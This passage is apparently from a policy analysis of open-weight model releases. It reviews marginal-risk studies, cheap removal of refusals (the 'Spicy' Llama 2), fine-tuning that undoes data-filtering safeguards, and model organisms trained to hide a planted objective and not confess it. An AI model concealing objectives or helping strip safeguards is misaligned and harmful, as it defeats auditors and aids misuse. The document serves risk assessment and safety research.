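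The cause of these differences is unclear because the researchers changed both the base model and the training method. They did not repeat the auditing game, so nobody knows whether human teams would find the copy as hard to investigate as the original.

#### What the case shows about rebuilding

Keeping the base model private did little to prevent a rebuild. The researchers needed a capable chat model to which they could add a hidden objective, and Llama 3.3 worked well enough. Because a public base could replace Claude, R no longer included the cost of pretraining.

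The case is weaker evidence of how hard the rebuild would have been for an outsider. Sheshadri and colleagues had the original documents and at least one of the original researchers, and they don't report the cost. An outsider with only the paper would have had to write a new set of documents and rediscover some of the details. The nine months between the original and the replication don't measure the difficulty either, since the researchers may have spent much of that time on other work.

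#### Why the researchers released it

The group published the copy because they thought the field would progress faster if more model organisms were public. They had found the original useful for comparing auditing techniques, and methods from the game had informed later audits of Anthropic's commercial models. They considered this model a good test because it seems to have a real objective, its flaw resembles a known problem in real models, and ordinary questioning doesn't expose the flaw.

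The model seems to have little potential for misuse, since adding chocolate to recipes would not help a criminal. It could still harm someone who mistook it for an ordinary chatbot, because one of its biases is to avoid telling people with health problems to see a doctor.

Others have since used the release. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up study, lists the weights, adapters, training data and tools for examining the model's internals among the things Sheshadri and colleagues made public. Anyone can now download the copy, and could use the data to train the same objective into a different base model.

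In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a larger collection, *AuditBench*, which contains 56 models built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. The researchers released these models too, and rebuilt the collection on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

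## Measuring what a checkpoint adds to what is already available

The makers of a model that puts chocolate in recipes could see without an experiment that it would not help a criminal. A group whose checkpoint can provide detailed information about biology or hacking has the harder task of estimating the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds beyond that posed by what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues published a framework for doing so in 2024.

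### The comparison that marginal risk requires

In the most direct test, researchers would give three groups of similar people the same harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it. One group could only search the web, another could also use the best existing open-weight models, and the last could search the web and use the new checkpoint.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that 5% of people succeed with web search alone, 14% with an existing model and 15% with the new checkpoint. The release then adds

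15% − max(14%, 5%) = 1 percentage point

The formula takes the maximum because someone intent on misuse will pick the best tool already available. Researchers who left out the existing models would credit the new checkpoint with all ten points, although people could get nine of them without it. Leaving out web search can also mislead, because if existing models waste people's time and the new one doesn't, the new one looks like an advance even when it is no better than a search engine.

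Risk depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does, as well as on the success rate. A checkpoint that is easier to run could lead more people to try, even if it doesn't make any of them more likely to succeed.

Basdevant and colleagues summarise the framework as six steps. A group worried that its helpful-only checkpoint would write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, might apply them like this:

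1. Specify the threat: who would send the emails, to whom, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk: how much phishing goes on without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and staff training.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, for example by testing whether the checkpoint's emails fool more people than emails written with other tools.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
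6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps about defences can determine how much a checkpoint adds, though they are easy to skip. If a filter blocks phishing emails because of the sender's behaviour, better wording won't get them through.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and bioweapons. They found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They also thought researchers disagreed so much because their studies had covered different steps of the framework. A researcher who shows that a model writes convincing phishing emails and another who shows that filters stop most phishing can both be right and still disagree about releasing the model. Two years later, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still didn't compare models systematically with existing tools.

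### The SecureBio study and its missing control

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a missing comparison can weaken a study. Several of the researchers worked at SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to reduce risks from biotechnology. The team asked 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, chosen partly because people today have a good deal of immunity to it.

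Each participant questioned two models side by side and could also search the web. One was Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, and the other was a version of Llama 2 70B without refusals, which the researchers called "Spicy". Other people had already removed the refusals for about $200. The researchers then spent about $20 more training Spicy on virology papers, but this did not appreciably change its abilities.

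Meta's model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to help. Within one to three hours, no participant collected everything needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. All but one said the Spicy model was much more helpful than Meta's. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, no matter how well developers had safeguarded the models.

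But nobody in the study worked with web search alone, as critics pointed out within days, so the results don't show whether or how much the models helped. Suppose the participants found 60% of the key information. If people with only web search would have found 10% in the same time, the models helped a lot. If they would have found 55%, the models hardly helped, and if they would have found 70%, the models made the participants do worse.

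Even the last possibility is plausible, since participants lost considerable time to false statements and to citations of papers that didn't exist. The researchers also say that online sources and scientific papers already contained enough information to work out several ways of getting the virus. This made it more important to include a group with only web search, which would have shown how much of this information people could find on their own.

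The participants' preference for the Spicy model doesn't show how much it adds to what a search engine provides, because they were comparing it with a model that refused to answer.

The study supports a narrower claim, that people can cheaply remove a model's refusals once they have its weights. The researchers had the right control for that claim, Meta's original model. They would have needed the other control to show that the modified model made a biological attack easier.

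Gopal and colleagues could reply that they were mainly concerned with future models and used Llama 2 as a stand-in. Their warning may well be correct. They expected better models to help more, but they didn't know whether Llama 2 helped at all, so they couldn't say how much better a model would have to be to pose the danger they warned about. Kapoor and colleagues cite the study among work linking open weights to bioweapons, and judge the research on that subject insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

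### Why removing refusals matters more in larger models

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have measured how much a model's refusals hide. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They estimate dangerous ability by multiplying two numbers:

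dangerous ability = K × C

K is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. C is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The table gives the biology results for five of Meta's Llama 3 models, using a removal method that the researchers applied to every size. The products use the researchers' rounded figures.

| Model size (weights) | Knowledge (K) | Compliance as released | Compliance without refusals | Product as released | Product without refusals |
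|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Removing the refusals changed the knowledge scores by no more than one percentage point, so the weights already contained the knowledge. The smallest and largest models look about equally safe as released, but without refusals the largest scores about twice as high as the smallest.

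The arithmetic explains why. If removing refusals raises compliance from C₀ to C₁, the safety gap is

K × (C₁ − C₀)

When a model goes from refusing nearly everything to refusing nearly nothing, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the gap is close to K. The same inexpensive change therefore gives a misuser little if the model has little knowledge, and gives more as developers build more knowledgeable models.

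The knowledge scores also make the difference between model sizes look smaller than it is. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still get 25% by guessing. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model's score is about 43% and the largest model's is 80%.

This kind of removal also damaged larger models less. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the smallest model's quality score fell from 80% to 58%, while the largest model's fell only from 97% to 92%. Another removal method did almost no damage at any size the researchers tested. With that method, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models complied with 98% and 99% of the dangerous biology requests.

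The safety gap on its own can be a misleading measure of danger. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it grew from slightly below zero in the smallest model to about 0.60 in the largest, partly because the larger models refused more often as released. Before modification, the smallest complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests and the largest with 21%. The score without refusals, which rose from 0.23 to 0.77, is a better guide to the risk of misuse.

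These are rough estimates from only two families of models. Multiplying K by C also assumes that a model handles dangerous questions as well as harmless ones, which may be too pessimistic.

The safety gap also compares a model only with an altered copy of itself. To find the marginal risk, researchers would have to compare that copy with the best altered models already public. This comparison matters when a group withholds a helpful-only version of a public base model. The withheld checkpoint contains about as much knowledge as the base, so the group's training mostly reduced refusals, and thousands of public derivatives already offer that.

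### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A developer releasing a new base model can't rely on its refusals, because outsiders will remove them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by testing how often the released version refused. For this reason, Wallace's team fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before its release.

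OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as this attacker would, making versions for biology and hacking and another trained only to stop refusing requests. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model's ability there was nowhere near a worrying level.

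The comparison models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, all leading open-weight models of the time, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

#### Biology

The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3 on four biology tests. The gpt-oss version scored one point higher on one test and lower on the other three.

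The modified gpt-oss did better against the three open-weight models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The differences on long written answers were too small to tell from chance. It clearly beat all three models on a new test of troubleshooting experiments, and so did the unmodified gpt-oss.

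SecureBio and OpenAI ran four more tests together. On average, the dangerous versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. The biology version beat the human expert baseline on long written answers but fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

#### Hacking

The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss at hacking. On professional-level hacking puzzles, its score rose slightly, but chance could explain the difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

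Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools, or gave up too early on promising approaches. These problems had little to do with hacking, and the model had already had extensive general training in carrying out long tasks, so the researchers weren't surprised that a short period of training in hacking didn't fix them.

#### What OpenAI concluded

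Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the ordinary model.

The study may overstate the added risk because the researchers didn't put the rival open-weight models through the same dangerous training. With that training, those models would probably have scored higher, so gpt-oss's lead over them may be smaller than it looks. The study may also understate the risk, since the specialist training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, and a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

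The comparison with o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's danger level, but it doesn't show that the release added nothing, because nobody outside OpenAI could download o3. Only the comparison with other open-weight models can show what the release added.

The study also measured models' test scores, whereas OpenAI defines the High level by how much a model helps beginners. No beginners took part. OpenAI had a comparison with existing models but, like the 2023 study, had no web-search group.

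OpenAI withheld the weights of the dangerous versions and described their training only in outline. Withholding them probably protects less than the word "dangerous" suggests, because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a web browser. The smaller gain from specialist data, some of which OpenAI held privately, is harder to copy.

#### How independent the outside review was

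METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the methods before the release. It read an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a similar experiment on another OpenAI model, then made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine. According to METR, these included five of its six most urgent recommendations, and OpenAI partly addressed the sixth.

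The review improved the study. METR asked for extra checks on the protocol test, and an earlier version of that test turned out to overestimate performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test, as METR had urged.

METR's unresolved concern was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the High danger level. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not say what they were or how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but have to trust OpenAI about how far o3 was from the High threshold.

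OpenAI also asked METR only for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its involvement isn't an endorsement of the decision.

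### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by Mira Murati, released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided the release was safe. The company trained helpful-only versions of Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

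Thinking Machines' reasoning resembles OpenAI's, but the company published much less evidence. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for the weapons and hacking tests. Willison remarked the day after the release that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The card's safety scores are for the model as released. On StrongREJECT, a test that uses harmful requests, Inkling and five other open-weight models all scored between 98.5% and 99.8%. These scores don't show what the models would do once somebody removed their refusals.

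The ordinary benchmarks provide some indirect support. The card compares Inkling with other open-weight models on 18 tests of general ability, in subjects such as science, coding and web research. On each test, at least one of the others beat it. A model that trails in so many areas is less likely to lead in a dangerous one, although it could still be unusually good at a particular skill.

Audio is an exception, since the card compares Inkling's audio scores only with those of a closed model. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's handling of sound and images might make harmful abilities easier to use. It found the results of its multimodal safety tests in line with those of other open-weight models, but published no figures that would let outsiders check.

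Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. According to Thinking Machines, they found no ability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had. These tests cover more ground than METR's review of methods because the testers worked with the model itself, but readers have only the company's summary of the findings.

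In both cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided how much added risk was acceptable. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but it gives outsiders good reason to ask for the scores and the thresholds. OpenAI published most of its scores, while Thinking Machines published neither scores nor thresholds for the most dangerous subjects.

### Whether similar public models make a release harmless

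OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on the argument that similar models were already public. The argument is sound when the public models are good substitutes.

But two models with similar average scores can differ on an important capability. The biology version of gpt-oss was close to its rivals on three tests and clearly ahead on the fourth. Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Inkling needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory even in its compressed form, so most casual users can't run it. An equally capable model that ran on a laptop would add a good deal of risk that a table of scores wouldn't show.

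How much a checkpoint adds can also depend on the date of the comparison. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 51.3% and its successor, K2.6, scored 71.3%. Inkling would be an advance of 12.5 points if compared only with K2.5, but it adds nothing on this test once K2.6 is available.

#### The rising baseline

A serious objection to this dependence on the date is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one even if each seems acceptable when assessed alone.

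Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some dangerous skill, and everyone agrees that 70 would be too dangerous to release. If each new release scores 3 points more than the last, the seventh will score

50 + 7 × 3 = 71

Each of the seven developers could truthfully report adding only 3 points. Some might report no measurable increase, because the margin of error on such tests can be several points.

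Wallace and colleagues warn that developers using their method should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since successive releases could otherwise push open-weight models to dangerous levels without any clear jump. Tse and colleagues make the same point and recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated gains call for a different threshold.

Released models can also help train later ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. A developer that measures only what its model can do on release day leaves out this contribution.

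The best reply is that a developer can't undo other people's releases. If the public already has a model that scores 68, withholding another model with the same score protects nobody, even if the earlier releases were regrettable. To keep small increases from adding up, a developer can also set a fixed limit and refuse to release, for example, a model that scores 71, even though it adds only 3 points.

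OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss included comparisons with both other open-weight models and a closed model below the company's danger level. Thinking Machines says that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered how accessible Inkling would be. But it says it based its decision mainly on the comparison with existing open-weight models, and it published no fixed limit, so the rising-baseline objection applies more strongly to its assessment than to OpenAI's.

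A fixed limit works only while every capable developer respects it. Once one company has released a model that scores 71, the next can correctly say that its own 71 adds nothing. Withholding can't then restore the limit, and society has to rely on its defences. Those may have improved in the meantime, in which case the old limit was perhaps too strict, but a developer can't assume this.

Small increases can also matter because they arrive early, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

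Most fine-tunes of public base models contribute little to this process, because the base model's developer has already raised the baseline. The objection applies more strongly to a checkpoint that a group has trained to be better at a dangerous skill, since publishing it could make it the best public model at that skill and give other people a more advanced model to build on.

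## When a fine-tuned checkpoint is hard to rebuild

If a group fine-tunes a public base model to be better at a dangerous skill, how easily outsiders can copy the result depends mostly on how much of the skill the base model already had.

### Exposing an ability and adding one

Fine-tuning can expose an ability that the base model already has. Removing refusals, for example, exposes knowledge that was already in the weights. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that most fine-tuning works this way, adding a minimal "wrapper" around capabilities that hardly change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes them to explain why hidden abilities come back so quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies that found models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Exposing an ability is easy to repeat, because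 anyone who downloads the base model already has the ability.

Fine-tuning can also add an ability, which can be difficult or expensive. The training data may be scarce, such as a laboratory's unpublished results, or telling good examples from bad ones may take rare expertise. If the group uses reinforcement learning, someone has to build the tasks and a reliable way to score the model's attempts, and running those attempts takes a lot of computing. At a hypothetical 50 cents an attempt, 10,000 tasks with 100 attempts each would cost $500,000, excluding salaries.

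Many fine-tunes do some of both. Let r be the base model's score on a dangerous task as released, e its score once somebody has removed its refusals and given it good prompts and tools, and f its score after the group's specialist training. The total gain splits into two parts:

f − r = (e − r) + (f − e)

The part in the first brackets is ability the group exposed, and the rest is ability it added. If r is 5%, e is 60% and f is 68%, the checkpoint looks 63 points more dangerous than the base, but anyone who can remove refusals gets 55 of those points. Withholding the checkpoint can deny them at most the other eight. OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss seems to fit this pattern, since most of its improvement came from removing refusals and adding a web browser.

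The split depends on measuring e accurately. A group that doesn't try hard to get the best performance from the base model will attribute too much to its own training, and so overestimate how much it protects by withholding the checkpoint.

Teaching a model a new habit, such as flattering its users or hiding an objective, takes very little information compared with teaching it new knowledge. That is why Kane and colleagues could make each of their model organisms in about two hours. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. They suspect that developers can keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, but can't do the same for propensities. As evidence, they cite other researchers who removed toxic text from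 the training data and got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate.

### Language models that never learned the material

Researchers can measure how much training it takes to add knowledge to a base model by first keeping that knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, did this with biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text, and for the others they first filtered out documents on topics related to biological threats.

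The stronger version of the filter discarded any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A more selective version had a small classifier model review the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The researchers preferred discarding too much to discarding too little. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

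The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options together.

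The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. In the multiple-choice format, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects. Filtering did no apparent damage to general ability, which the researchers checked with tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

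#### How much training the models withstood

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few dozen to several hundred steps, so the filtered models withstood more than ten times as many.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject didn't change. Training on unrelated text can bring out what a model already knows, but it can't teach the model facts that the text doesn't contain.

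Overcoming this resistance appears to cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these fine-tuning runs takes about ten hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and costs about $50. They conclude that someone who already had a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. Full recovery may cost somewhat more, because they treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood that many.

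O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only fairly harmless material. Assembling truly dangerous material might require much rarer expertise. But O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

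A group may take a base model whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject, then train it on that subject. If the group had to pay experts to write the new training data, an imitator can't reproduce the checkpoint with only $50 of computing. If the group withholds both the checkpoint and the data, the imitator has to pay for expert-written data too.

#### Supplying the information in the prompt

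Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. With help from a Claude model, they wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with the summary that answered it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

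O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model probably offers limited extra help in such cases, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. The result still weakens the case for withholding some fine-tunes. If fine-tuning mainly taught the model facts from published papers, an outsider may get much of the benefit by giving those papers to the base model. Fine-tuning that taught a practical skill would be harder to replace this way.

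#### Whether the missing data explains the resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the filtered models resisted tampering because they lacked the information. After preprocessing that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, a filtered model needed only 293 steps to reach about 69% accuracy on the training questions, almost the same as the unfiltered model. On questions outside the training set, it still scored lower than the unfiltered model, at 54% compared with 60%, though results varied by several points between runs. The study gives good reason to doubt that any particular number of steps reliably measures protection, but it doesn't show that a model can acquire missing facts without data.

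Other researchers are trying to make relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text while also suppressing medical knowledge, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For a model with 1 billion weights, relearning the subject took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If this works in larger models and against more sophisticated attacks, rebuilding a withheld fine-tune from such a base would take far more training.

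#### What O'Brien and colleagues released

O'Brien and colleagues released their 6.9-billion-parameter models, including the unfiltered baseline, versions with each kind of filtering, and versions with post-training safeguards. They wanted other researchers to be able to study how removing part of the training data changes a model's behaviour and internal workings, which requires models that differ only in that respect. They considered the risk low because their models were weaker than existing open-weight models of similar size. They also released the code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, calling this a precaution.

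They therefore published the checkpoints and withheld the data, the opposite of what Kane and colleagues did. This makes sense for a filtered model, because the weights don't contain the dangerous knowledge and an attacker would need the withheld documents to add it.

Filtering a subject out of a base model's training data can't protect anything by itself if an equally capable unfiltered base model is public, because an imitator will start from that one. The missing knowledge would become a real obstacle only if the developers of the best open-weight models all filtered out the same subject.

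### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Biological sequence models resemble language models but learn from DNA or proteins instead of words. One of the best known, the Arc Institute's Evo 2, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes its developers as saying that they "excluded genomic sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotic hosts". Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals. The developers wanted to share the model openly without spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people.

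According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, leaving the genomes of human viruses out of Evo 2's training data made the model worse at modelling their DNA and predicting how they behave. But those genomes are available from public databases, so an attacker doesn't have to create the missing data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when both the data and the weights are public, leaving data out slows or deters misusers but doesn't block them.

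#### What fine-tuning recovered

Black and colleagues fine-tuned the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next letter better. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing would score 4. Fine-tuning lowered the median from 3.84 to 2.16 on the genomes used for fine-tuning, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 other viral genomes. A comparison model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73 on those 12 genomes, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models could be due to chance.

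The researchers also tested the models on a prediction task relevant to misuse, involving a virus that was not in any of the models' training data. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, and a specialised tool for the same task scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore recovered part of the ability, but anyone who wanted it already had a better tool.

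*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests and the computing they used. The computing needed depended heavily on how closely the test viruses resembled those in the training data. For close relatives, 0.72 hours of training on an H100, which costs about $3 at $4 an hour, was enough for Evo 2 to predict sequences about as well as it predicted harmless ones. For more distant relatives, much longer training reduced perplexity by about 20% in one experiment and had no significant effect in another.

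In a separate test, the researchers compared the model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory results. Fine-tuning for 28.9 hours, at a cost of about $116 at the same price per hour, raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was close to the score of ESM-2, a public protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. Wei and colleagues got nearly the same result without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity. The original model had apparently learned part of the seemingly missing knowledge from the other DNA it was trained on, though that knowledge was hard to extract.

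They describe Evo 2's abilities as still limited after these changes and not easy to exploit. Neither study can show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored, because nobody has trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on the excluded viruses.

#### Protein models with and without the filter

Maiwald and colleagues solved that problem by training their own models with the ESM-2 design. At each of several sizes, they trained one model on all the proteins and others on data with viral proteins removed. They then measured how much fine-tuning a model trained on the filtered data needed to catch up with the one trained on everything.

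Filtering worked better in larger models. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion weights improved the unfiltered models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much. Filtering therefore mostly limited predictions about viral proteins, as the researchers intended.

Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. The table shows the computing needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral protein sequences. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar range for the largest model, and the other costs are based on the same prices.

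| Model size (weights) | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Restoring the model with 3 billion weights cost roughly 30 to 80 times as much as restoring the one with 150 million, which is 20 times smaller. If another twentyfold increase in size raised the cost by the same factor, restoring a model with 60 billion weights would cost between about $1,500 and $6,600. That is a guess from very few points, and the cost was already growing more slowly between the two largest sizes. Maiwald and colleagues say only that the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

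These figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data. The researchers consider this reasonable because most of the data is public. The figures measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk of harm from that.

One result suggests that restricting data could work better than restricting checkpoints. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, and the remaining families didn't make up for the loss. Transfer to distant relatives was also weak in Evo 2. Together, these findings mean that an attacker generally needs data fairly close to the virus in question. Controlling access to that data would therefore be a real barrier, though mainly for data that isn't public yet.

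#### What these groups withheld

Maiwald and colleagues withheld the most, including the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code, because their main finding could help someone reverse a safeguard. They published the finding anyway to show that developers need other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data. Their paper gives the information needed to reproduce the results, and all the sequences come from public sources.

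Black and colleagues removed some details from their methods and share their code only on reasonable request. They don't mention the fine-tuned weights when they explain these precautions. Wei and colleagues argue that their study doesn't add to the threat, because the data and software they used for fine-tuning were already public. They don't say in their ethics statement whether they would release the weights.

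### When withholding a fine-tune helps

Withholding a fine-tune of a public base protects most when four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The training data is scarce. Outsiders can't download it, buy it cheaply or have a language model write it.
2. Repeating the training is expensive for other reasons too, such as long reinforcement learning or experts' time.
3. No public model does the job nearly as well, and neither does the base model when a user removes its refusals or puts the relevant documents in the prompt.
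4. The group also restricts the recipe, including any large collection of the model's outputs that others could train on.

Someone who wants to misuse a model will take the easiest route available, so a good public substitute or a published recipe can make withholding ineffective even when the checkpoint is otherwise hard to rebuild. Either scarce data or expensive training can partly make up for the lack of the other. A group with ordinary data but a $5 million training run may still have a checkpoint worth guarding, provided nobody can cheaply train an imitation on its outputs.

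A group can also misjudge how scarce its data is. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that companies and states may hold datasets that outsiders can't assess. A rival government may have data that no hobbyist could get, and withholding the checkpoint would then protect against the hobbyist but not the government.

As an invented example that meets all four conditions, suppose a security company fine-tunes an open-weight model on ten years of confidential reports from break-ins that clients paid it to attempt. It then spends $3 million on reinforcement learning in simulated networks. In tests, the model completes attacks that no public model can complete, even with refusals removed. The company publishes only the scores. An imitator can't obtain the reports, would have to build the simulations, and can't download a substitute. Stealing the checkpoint may then be the cheapest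 option, so the protection depends on the company's security. The protection may also be brief, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months.

The restored protein models from Maiwald and colleagues don't meet the conditions. The missing sequences are public, and restoring even the largest model cost less than $80 in computing. Most importantly, fine-tuning only brought the filtered models up to the level of unfiltered ones, and ESM-2 is public, unfiltered and trained for more than three times as many steps. Withholding the weights therefore keeps very little from someone who can download ESM-2, though an imitator without the prepared data and the code would need some extra time.

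## What withholding costs other researchers, and forms of partial access

Withholding a checkpoint keeps it from honest researchers as well as from people who would misuse it. When withholding gives little protection, as with most cheap fine-tunes of public models, even a modest loss to research can justify publishing the checkpoint.

### What researchers do with weights

Outsiders who read about a withheld model cannot directly check its reported behaviour. They can sometimes use the recipe to train a similar model, but not an identical one. If the first group reports bad answers 40% of the time and a second group's retrained model gives them 25% of the time, nobody can tell whether the first group measured badly or the second trained a slightly different model. With the original checkpoint, the second group could run its own tests on the model the paper describes.

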